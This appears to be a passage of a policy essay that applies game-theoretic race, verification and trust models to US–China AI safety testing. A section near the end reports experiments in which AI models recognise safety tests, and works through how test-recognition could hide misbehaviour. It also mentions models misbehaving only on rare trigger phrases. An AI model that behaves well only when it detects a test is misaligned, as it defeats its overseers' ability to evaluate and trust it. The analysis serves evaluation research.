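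If each state knows only its own capability, its equilibrium safety level is that capability divided by 1 + e, up to a maximum of 1. A chooses 0.7 and B chooses 0.5. A wins by 0.7 to 0.5, with a 30% chance of disaster. Weaker states take more risk because they suspect they are behind.

Making both capabilities public makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. In a close race, A knows that B gets nothing from losing and would drop every precaution to win, which would give B a score of 1.0. To match that, A cuts its safety level to 0.4, and the chance of disaster doubles from 30% to 60%. But if B's capability were only 0.2, A could see that it was far ahead and choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster would fall from 30% to zero.

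The next table averages over all the capabilities that two states might have, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but governments with AI industries know something about their own capabilities. A joint test would move them from private information (the fourth column) towards public information (the fifth). This raises the danger when capabilities range widely and lowers it when both μ and enmity are low. When information is private, the winner is reckless only if both states are weak, whereas public information makes it reckless whenever they are close in capability. Both situations become rarer as μ grows, but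 the chance that both states are weak falls faster.

Armstrong and colleagues don't treat this as a general argument for secrecy. They note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreements.

### A race that depends partly on luck

A slightly better research team can still lose. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep two states and the same choice of safety level, but make the chance of winning depend on the lead in score:

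chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the race Armstrong and colleagues studied.

When luck also affects who wins, public information is more dangerous than private information only if m is high. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two at an m of about 6. Close rivals cut corners when a tiny lead decides the race, so they quickly become more careful once luck plays a part. Weak states that know only their own capability become careful more slowly.

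Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States then built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race.

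The example shows that a boast isn't the same as public information. A joint test could help by making claims about capability credible. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Fear of being behind can't explain that part of the build-up.

### What a gap does to the leader and the laggard

In both of these models, states choose once and then race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets two states wait. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level after each round. Its rival can see its level. A state can wait, use the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, or (from level 2) use a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 the technology is safe.

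A gap in knowledge can then be safer or more dangerous than a tie. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning with what it knows, the laggard waits and the danger stays low. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough, it risks moving early, and the leader may hurry to finish first. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because both states can use a version they understand better. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about close races because the leader always wins in their model, whereas here the laggard can win by moving early.

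The states studied by Roussel and colleagues have only two choices, to pause or to race towards superintelligence. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. Let C be the cost of that disaster, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Let W be the winner's advantage, r the 15% risk, σ (sigma) the uncertainty about the technology, and q the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

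C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − exp(−r/σ)) × q − 1,

and should pause even if its rival races if

C ≥ ((1 − r) × W/r) × (exp(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

The table gives the lowest C that meets each condition when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. A state that leads by 0.2 on the model's capability scale has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| | Level rivals | Leader, ahead by 0.2 | Laggard, behind by 0.2 |
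|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if its rival pauses | 1.6 | Any cost | 3.6 |
| Pauses even if its rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Suppose two states believe they are level, and a joint test then shows that one leads by 0.2. If C is 5, they were in a trust dilemma and might have raced out of fear. After the test, the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard, knowing this, should pause too. If C is only 2, the test result does harm, because the states could have paused together when they thought they were level, but now the laggard will race while the leader pauses.

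This example assumes that both states accept the result. In the model, they always know the gap. Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about the gap would make a pause more likely, but they did not model that.

### Learning whether a rival is speeding up

Information can also let a state respond to what its rival is doing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change their speed of development at any time, from a pause to full speed. In the model, safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than full-speed development. There is no danger until the most capable system gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster may end both companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh write that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

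The companies can "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does. Suppose the danger is a constant rate, λ (lambda), whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Let α (alpha) be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β (beta) the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Pacing is an equilibrium if λ is at least (1 − g) × (α − β), and racing is an equilibrium if λ is at most (1 − g) × α. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, only racing is an equilibrium if λ is below 0.5, only pacing is if λ is above 1, and both are in between.

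In that middle range, each company can keep to the slower pace because it expects that if it speeds up, its rival will too. This works only if the rival finds out in time, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a system and revealing it. If the slower pace is half of full speed and systems stay hidden for six months, a company that cheats gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed work before its rival can react. If the danger never rises far enough to stop a race that has begun, companies can keep to the slower pace only when the delay is below some limit, so prompt disclosure makes the race safer.

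Disclosure makes no difference when the danger is so low that pacing is not an equilibrium even with full openness, or so high that the companies can pace however long the delay.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found something similar in a race where a company that stops cannot start again. If monitoring is very noisy, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. If monitoring is precise enough, both eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second.

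These results differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues because of when states can respond. In the Armstrong race, a state that learns its rival's capability can only adjust its own safety level. If the state can also respond later, its rival has a reason not to speed up. A single joint test provides the kind of information states have in the Armstrong race, while regular tests of unreleased systems would come closer to the kind that supports pacing.

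### Sharing scores, warnings or safety methods

A joint test can produce capability scores, findings about danger and better safety methods, and a state could share any of these without the others. The table shows how sharing each one would affect the danger in these models. Few of the models include findings or methods directly, so several entries are inferences from changing one of a model's numbers.

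| Model | Capability scores | Findings about danger | Safety methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Raise the danger if μ is high; can lower it if μ and enmity are low | Lower it if a disaster looks worse | Lower it if safety costs less speed |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Lower it unless small leads are decisive | Lower it if a disaster looks worse | Lower it if safety costs less speed |
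| Stafford and colleagues | No comparison, since states always know them | Lower it if states stop using the riskiest version | Large improvements lower it; small ones can raise it |
| Roussel and colleagues | Depends on the gap and the cost of a disaster | Make a pause more likely | Can make a pause less likely |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Help pacing if they quickly reveal a speed-up | Make pacing more likely | Make pacing more likely |

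The Armstrong race shows how large these effects could be. Suppose everyone's capability is public, μ is 2 and e is 1, so the average danger is 42%. A joint finding convinces both states that a disaster would be twice as bad, compared with a safe win, as they had thought. Losing to the rival now looks only half as bad as a disaster, so e falls to 0.5 and the danger to 23%. A shared method can help as much. If it halves the speed lost to safety, the effect is the same as doubling μ. With e at 1, doubling μ from 1 to 2 lowers the danger from 67% to 42%.

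A safety warning can reveal its sender's progress as well as the danger. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds solid evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. Defenders can use the warning to protect themselves. But advanced laboratories are more likely to find such dangers, so a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up.

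Suppose 60% of laboratories that find a certain danger are advanced, and a rival speeds up after a warning only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the laboratory that published it is advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. Publishing a warning is worth 2 to either laboratory before subtracting any losses. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories have more to lose, so they publish only two-thirds as often as the others. If a government reward raises the value of a warning from 2 to 3, laboratories publish 50% more warnings, but the rival speeds up after three-quarters of them.

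Warnings still lower the overall risk of an accident if preventing one is the sender's only reward, because the sender would otherwise stay silent. Large rewards of other kinds can remove this guarantee. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can greatly reduce how often a public warning provokes a rival. The players in Ding's model are companies, but governments that share findings would face the same problem, which is a reason to tell the people who can fix a danger before telling everyone.

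Sharing safety methods brings a different problem, because a small improvement can lead states to take more risk. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version of the technology has a 21% chance of causing a disaster, both states avoid it, and the example's numbers give about a 4% chance that the race ends in disaster. If a shared method cuts the 21% to 16%, both states start using the most powerful version immediately, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17%. A larger improvement would have made the race safer.

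Roussel and colleagues' formulas support the same conclusion. If a method cut the risk of racing from 15% to 5% without slowing anyone down, the minimum C at which level rivals would pause together would rise from 1.6 to 6.8.

This can't happen in the Armstrong race, because every team there tries to deploy its AI whatever the risk, so the two results are consistent. A small safety improvement may lead states to go ahead if they are holding back out of fear, but if they are already using their most powerful systems, it makes those systems safer. Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety research is more likely to reduce the danger when enmity is high, which is a reason to share it even with a hostile rival. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a partial advance until it is large enough to do good.

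A leader can also share knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

### Which results survive a change of assumptions?

The claim that more information makes a race more dangerous holds only under some conditions. Even in the original race, it depends on enmity and μ. Luck or the chance to react can reverse it. It is most believable late in a close race, when a small lead decides who wins and neither side has time to respond.

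A more robust result is that states take more care when a small lead matters less. A small lead matters less when capability differs widely in the Armstrong race, when luck plays a larger part in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, and when the technology is more uncertain in Roussel and colleagues' model. Doubling σ to 0.2 in Roussel and colleagues' formulas lowers the two thresholds for evenly matched rivals from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

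Enmity never makes a race safer in the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu or Stafford and their colleagues. But in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, when danger is constant and progress is visible, a company that suffers more from its rival's progress gains more if both slow down. In the earlier example, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the danger needed to make pacing an equilibrium from 0.5 to 0.25. Harm from a rival's success can therefore support restraint, as long as each side can see and respond to what the other does.

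Pausing out of self-interest also makes sense only if a state's own restraint makes a disaster less likely. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the expected loss from a disaster is the same for the state that deploys first and the state that follows. Kapelko (2026) explains in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* that the loss then does not affect the decision to go first, however large it is. A frightening test result would therefore not slow such a race.

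Nobody has fitted any of these models to data on real states. Their numbers are illustrative, except for a few based on expert opinion, such as the 15% risk, and no government can measure its "enmity" on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers chose the historical cases to illustrate a mechanism.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a laboratory race in which the best predictor of a player's unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who fell behind also took more risks. These findings come from exploratory analyses, and the players were volunteers, not governments. Ding gives an example from industry. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Competitors can therefore react to news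 of progress, although OpenAI's reaction had nothing to do with safety.

For the United States and China, the effect would depend heavily on which systems they tested. Both can already download published models, so neither would learn much about the other's progress from testing them. They would learn more from scores for unreleased systems, which could reveal one side's sudden speed-up in time for the other to respond. But a single set of scores that showed the two countries nearly level might do more harm than good.

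## Can verification take the place of trust?

Two states in a prisoner's dilemma can both keep an agreement if each is likely enough to catch the other cheating. Verification means checking, with technology or people, that a state did what it said it did. It reduces the expected gain from cheating, so it can work even when a rival has bad motives. How well it works depends on how soon inspectors find a violation and how much inspection each state will accept.

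### How likely must detection be?

Take the shared safety test again, in the version where a state gets 5 for cheating an honest partner. Call this payoff T. Mutual compliance is worth C = 4 to each state, and a renewed race, in which both cheat, is worth R = 2. Suppose a state that catches its partner cheating stops complying too, so the cheating state ends up with R. Let q be the chance that this happens in time, before the cheating state has secured its advantage. Cheating is then worth qR + (1 − q)T on average, and compliance pays if

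C ≥ qR + (1 − q)T.

Rearranging gives q(T − R) ≥ T − C, and so

q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With these numbers, q must be at least (5 − 4) / (5 − 2), or 1/3. A fairly modest chance of detection is enough because a state that cheats gains only 1 if it is not caught and loses 2 if it is.

The rival's motives affect this result through T. If a state doesn't know how tempted its rival is, it has to plan for the worst case it considers plausible. If T could be as high as 10, q must be at least 6/8, or 75%. An agreement is therefore still possible when motives are in doubt, but it requires closer inspection.

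Late detection does not count towards q. Suppose inspectors discover 90% of violations, but two-thirds of those discoveries come after the cheating state has released its model and won the customers. Then q is only 0.3, and cheating is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1, slightly more than compliance. Penalties after the event can help. If sanctions reduced the payoff to 4.5 when the discovery came late, cheating would be worth 3.8 and compliance would again be the better choice.

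False alarms make compliance less attractive. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 10% of the time, and the race then resumes, compliance is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. The required q rises from 33% to 40%. This matters for AI because test scores are noisy, and a disappointing score may come from a software fault.

Some trust in conduct is still necessary. The calculation assumes that the partner will comply as long as complying is in its interest. A state that expects its partner to cheat anyway can expect to get 2 by cheating and 0 by complying, so mutual cheating remains an equilibrium. Verification adds a second equilibrium, in which both states comply, but reaching it still requires each state to expect the other to comply.

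### How much inspection will a state accept?

If states could always inspect each other more closely, they could raise q as far as necessary. Yet states have seldom agreed to limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is what inspectors learn along the way. In their model, one state may arm in secret, and the other may monitor it and may respond by attacking or by arming too. A deal between them has to meet two requirements:

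- **Transparency:** monitoring must reveal cheating often enough to deter it.
- **Security:** monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

Inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. If they learned only whether a state was complying, two states could always reach a deal by increasing the monitoring until it deterred cheating, however tempting cheating was. But when every level of monitoring is either too weak to deter cheating or too revealing to be safe, no deal is possible.

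Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because, they argue, it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, so the inspectors could never reassure the world that the programmes were over. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits on arms without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which each side's spies could monitor without inspections.

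The arms races in these cases and the Cold War account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the importance of the cases, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Iraq may have had another motive, since its government planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. But the warship example is good evidence that states find it easier to limit what they can observe from outside.

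According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worse when the restricted activity is small, quick and similar to civilian work, and when other secrets are close by. AI has all of these features. A developer can copy a model quickly, and the same model may answer customers' questions and find flaws in a rival's software. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual use to some degree. States want to limit its military uses without losing the civilian ones. A tester given full access to a model to check one dangerous skill could also examine its other skills and its design.

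The table applies the trade-off to the testing game, using invented numbers. The "loss" is the harm the tested state suffers from what its partner learns, whether or not the state cheats. The state will accept inspection only if C minus this loss is at least R, so the loss can be at most 2.

| What the partner may do | Chance of catching cheating in time | Loss to the tested state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
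| Read the test report | 10% | 0 | Cheating pays |
| Put its own questions to the model | 40% | 1 | A deal is possible |
| Examine the weights | 90% | 3 | The state refuses |

If the state lost 2.5 instead of 1 by letting the partner question the model, none of these arrangements would work. This loss is probably largest in tests of dangerous skills such as hacking, which are also the skills governments most want proof about.

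### An agreement that runs out of time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan studies a leading country and a follower that consider pausing research on more capable AI while continuing safety research. The game has four stages:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m. This is the rate, per month, at which monitoring would reveal a secret advance.
2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each pays 27 × m for the monitoring.
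3. Each country secretly decides whether to pause or to advance.
4. If only one advances and the other finds out in time, the other decides whether to restart its own programme.

Before monitoring costs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances undetected gets 3.2, and its paused rival gets 0.6. To deter a country from advancing secretly, the probability of detection, q, must therefore be at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1), or about 32%.

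If findings occur at an average rate of m per month, the chance of one within a response window of w months is 1 − exp(−m × w). At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, so the leader has 12 months to respond. An m of 0.032 is enough for that window, although a finding would take 31 months on average.

Such weak monitoring works only as a deterrent. If the follower cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. A cautious government might want to reduce that chance to 10%, in case its rival miscalculated. By Gan's formula, this would take six times as much monitoring and reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause.

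The problem gets worse as the pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing. In Gan's example, it doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has the same distance to cover but more computing power, so the leader has less time to respond and needs more monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
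|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1, so voluntary cooperation is possible only until about month 19, when the response window falls below 6.9 months. Neither country has visibly gained on the other by then. The agreement lasts until almost month 32 if monitoring costs half as much, but it is impossible from the start if monitoring costs twice as much. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only until about month 11. If the follower also agrees to match the leader's safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25.5, because the pause is then worth more to both countries.

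Countries that are more evenly matched have less time. In the main example, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as it catches up. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months by doing the research itself. An agreement between two such countries could not start unless monitoring became cheaper.

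These dates change a great deal if governments accept the risks in Gan's own model of AI development, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, instead of the game's milder ones. A country that caught its rival cheating would at first prefer to stay paused because a race would be so dangerous. Its threat to restart would not be credible until safety research had made a race less deadly, so an agreement would be possible only from about month 6 to month 10. With Gan's lower estimate of the danger, a pause would be worth so little that the agreement would last only a few days.

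The game also treats being overtaken as a serious loss in itself. In the example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it might expose, so the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe would make agreement even harder.

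The shrinking response window is a more robust result than any of the dates, because it appears in every variation Gan tries that has a window at all. An inspection system that finds violations within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, when the follower needs only 8.6 months. As their computing power grows, states that test each other's models once a year could have the same problem.

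### Could the chips do the checking?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way to make monitoring less intrusive. Manufacturers would add a secure processor to each advanced AI chip. The processor could confirm facts about the chip's computations, such as that a training run had stayed within an agreed limit, without an inspector seeing the model. The chip's owner would know what the processor was confirming and could refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such hardware could help resolve the trade-off between transparency and security.

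They compare two kinds of agreement. In one, the chips only verify compliance, and states respond to violations by other means. In the other, the chips also enforce rules by blocking forbidden computations, and no state can change those rules alone.

An agreement based on verification alone could collapse suddenly. Each state would still have huge amounts of unrestricted computing power, which it could immediately use for methods the agreement banned, so one discovered violation might set off a very fast and dangerous race. Rules built into the chips would slow down a state that wanted to leave, because it would have to break the protection on its chips or make new ones.

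Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that verification alone would probably be more stable overall than rules built into the chips. With verification alone, either state can abandon the agreement at once, so a cheating state gains only a small lead before its rival responds. If the rules were built in, a state that secretly found a way round them could pull ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. It could also refuse to approve the update that would lift those restrictions. Verification alone would be worse if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, but they do not find this particularly plausible at present.

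Their model of stability is simple. Mutual compliance is worth 1, winning a race is worth V, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. Let d be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and let p be the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement if

V × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With V at 1.5 and d at 10%, the agreement is stable as long as p is below 74%. Fast detection would keep p near 50%, comfortably below that limit. But if V is 2, p must be below 56%, and if V is 3, even instant detection is not enough. Aarne and Petrie choose 1.5 as a compromise, and note that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would have a V between 2 and 10. Their optimism therefore depends on assuming that governments care much more about keeping what they have than about winning more.

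States would also have to trust the chips. A manufacturer might build in a hidden weakness, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals design the secure processor together, or that each chip carry two processors, one from each side, and lock if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 tampered chips. This could deter a state from secretly training a large model, which takes many chips. It would hardly deter a state that wanted to smuggle out a finished model, because a single tampered chip might be enough, and inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of picking it.

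### What would a safety test have to prove?

Inspectors can check a limit on computing power by counting chips and measuring how much they are used. A safety test examines how a model behaves, which is harder to confirm. A state that receives a reassuring result from its rival needs to know that the testers ran the test, that the tested model is the one in use, and that the model's behaviour in the test predicts its behaviour in use.

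Good records can provide much of the evidence that a test took place. The partner can send new questions at short notice, ask for the full responses and, if it has access to the model, repeat a sample of the test. Secure chips might one day confirm that a particular test program ran. None of this proves that the testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, so the protocol also has to set a minimum level of effort.

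To show that the tested model is the one in use, a developer can compute a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from the file of weights. The code changes if anyone changes the weights, but it doesn't reveal them. An inspector could compare the fingerprint from the test with one from the machines that serve customers.

But a model's behaviour also depends on the instructions, filters and tools around it. When UK AISI / CAISI (2026) compared a Chinese model with leading American ones in July 2026, they tested the closed American models with the safeguards off to measure their maximum capabilities. Customers get versions with the safeguards on, but the fingerprint could be the same either way, so a report has to describe the whole system. A matching fingerprint also provides no information about any stronger model that a developer keeps for its own use.

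The hardest thing to establish is that a test predicts what the model will do later, because many models now recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports on experiments by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore that put models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu into fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Within a few months, the Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising such tests to nearly matching American models. Claude Opus 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, scored nearly 80% on this measure. DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

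Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations that gave it the opportunity, but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of test scenarios, it will misbehave in only 2% of all test scenarios. Testers who run 100 independent scenarios then have an 87% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If the model recognises 99% of the scenarios, that chance falls below 10%, and if it recognises all of them, testers will never see it misbehave, however many scenarios they run.

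Honesty between the two states does not solve this problem. Both could run the test carefully, use the deployed model and share every transcript, and still reach the same wrong conclusion. More trust could even do harm if it led each to accept the other's reassuring result without looking for further evidence. Verifying the testers' conduct doesn't help either, because they have done nothing wrong.

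However, a model that notices a scenario is artificial may still behave as it would elsewhere. Neo Research's founder, Clement Neo, warns of what models could do with the ability to recognise tests, but the experiments do not show that the Chinese models used it to hide dangerous behaviour. Recognising a test also affects tests of skill less than tests of intentions. A model can't complete a hard hacking task by pretending, so a high score is still informative, though a low one may not be. For evidence about intentions, states would also need to monitor models in real use, which exposes more about customers and operations than a test does.

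### Testing a rival's model without its consent

Some of these checks need no agreement when a developer publishes a model's weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has repeatedly tested Chinese models this way.

In April 2026 the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented American chips. CAISI (2026) first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, on a set of difficult science questions, to rule out errors in its set-up. It then ran nine sets of tasks it had chosen in advance, including some that outsiders had never seen. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was closer to one released eight months earlier. For example, it scored 44% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

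DeepSeek chose which tests to publish, and a developer may choose ones its model does well on, so the gap doesn't prove that DeepSeek reported anything falsely. The American government could find the gap without asking DeepSeek or the Chinese government for anything. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI also reported security weaknesses and censorship in DeepSeek's models. It has since assessed Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and UK AISI has run its own cyberattack tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

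The evaluation of Kimi K3 shows how much access to a model's weights matters. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 but did not plan to publish its weights until later that month. Before then, the British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, had to work around the way the model was hosted and ran only a selection of their cyber tests. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single set of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. They still learned a good deal, including that Kimi K3 could complete a simulated attack on a company network, which it did in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed.

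Chinese testers can't do the same with the leading American models, because the companies keep the weights private. They would have to send questions through a service the developer controls. The developer could see the questions, refuse to answer, change the model from one day to the next, or block the account. The testers also couldn't turn off the safeguards or confirm which model produced the answers.

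One-sided testing avoids the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, as spying on warships did. The tested country has already made the weights public, so it gives away no further secrets, and the tester reveals none of its questions. This helps considerably with subjects such as cyberattacks, where neither government would share its best tests.

But the method covers only what developers choose to publish, and a company can stop publishing at any time. It can't detect a secret training run or a more capable model that a company has withheld. It also can be used only after release. UK AISI / CAISI reported on Kimi K3 within a week, which might be soon enough for a rival to adjust its plans but not to prevent the release.

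Having a model's weights does not settle every doubt about it either. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". For instance, a model might behave badly only in response to a rare phrase that no tester thought to try. American testers would therefore have trouble proving to a suspicious Congress that a Chinese model is safe, even with complete access to the model.

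The Chinese government has its own reason to doubt the American results, because CAISI keeps some of its tests private and DeepSeek can't repeat them. A joint protocol could help by letting Chinese testers run an agreed public version alongside the private one, but it would not give them the weights of American models. An agreement that relied on one-sided testing would let the United States check Chinese models for itself, while China would have to depend on reports from American companies and the American government.

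## Must trust come first, or can joint testing build it?

Unless developers publish their models, two states have to agree on checks before either can carry them out. People who follow the talks between the United States and China disagree about whether the governments must trust each other before reaching such agreements or can start without trust and build it by working together.

### The dispute over the order

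George Chen, a partner at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, thinks trust must come first. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote him on the September meeting in New York: "The substance will come only after mutual trust is built." He still considered the meeting a success because both sides promised to keep talking. He would leave distillation and AI weapons for later meetings.

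Sun Chenghao, of the Tsinghua centre in Beijing, told the same reporters that the proposed incident channel does not require "strategic mutual trust" because it is based on weaknesses both countries share. But earlier direct lines have not always worked. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

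Dong thinks cooperation should come before trust, the reverse of the usual advice. Cold War governments used seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions. Dong wants scientists from several countries to develop similar tools for AI, including tests that third parties can repeat, tamper-evident records of what a model did, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about its weights. Dong accepts that arms control offers only limited guidance, since models change quickly and may behave differently when tested.

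Sheehan calls trust between the two superpowers "both unrealistic and unnecessary". In what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country makes its own models safer because this serves its interests, whatever the other does. The two would still share testing methods, but neither would offer safety work in exchange for something else, such as looser chip controls. He hopes the talks will give each side confidence in the other's understanding of the risks, not in its intentions. An official who claims to take a danger "very seriously" may be lying, but a longer conversation often shows whether anyone on that side has thought about it.

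These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of cooperation. Chen is discussing the most sensitive subjects, and Sun an emergency line. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's approach for exchanging test methods now, but expect limits on releases only after the two sides have restored "a minimum level of trust".

Acting in parallel works when a state would run a test for its own sake, because it loses nothing if its rival does not run one. It works less well when caution would put the state behind its rival. A government that would delay a powerful model only if its rival did the same still needs some trust that the rival will delay too.

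Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, traces part of the dispute to diplomatic culture. Western governments tend to think that rules and openness gradually build trust, while Chinese diplomats more often see trust as a precondition. The commentators do not divide this way. Xiao, Sun and Dong all work at the Tsinghua centre and would all start without trust, while Chen works for an American firm. Xiao's description may fit Chinese officials better than it fits these academics.

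In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao also expects small practical steps to rebuild some trust, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises on AI failures. Whether they succeed depends on what each side can learn from them about the other.

### How a costly step can reveal motives

Under Kydd's theory of reassurance, set out in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), a cooperative step should change a rival's mind only if a trustworthy state would take it and an exploitative one would not. A promise that requires no sacrifice is unconvincing because an exploitative state will make it as readily as a trustworthy one.

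If a state's partner in the testing game will test faithfully only when it trusts that state, an exploiter gains more from being trusted than a trustworthy state does. Without trust, both sides test in name only and each gets 2. Once trusted, a trustworthy state tests faithfully and gets 4, a gain of 2, while an exploiter cheats and gets 5, a gain of 3.

Now suppose the state can convince its partner by making a gesture, and either kind of state would lose the same amount by making it. If the loss is 1, both kinds will make the gesture. If it is 2.5, only the exploiter will, because only the exploiter gains more than that from convincing the partner. If it is 3.5, neither will. So no equal loss will lead only the trustworthy state to make the gesture. For that, the trustworthy state must lose at most 2 and the exploiter at least 3.

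In Kydd's model, the costs differ because the gesture is an earlier round of the same game. An exploiter that cooperates in this round gives up a chance to cheat. Let the first round be worth α (alpha) times as much as the second, and let t be each state's trust in the other's motives. If trustworthy states test faithfully in the first round and exploiters cheat, each state knows what it is dealing with by the second. A trustworthy state will be faithful in the first round if

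t(4α + 4) + (1 − t)(0 + 2) ≥ t(3α + 2) + (1 − t)(2α + 2).

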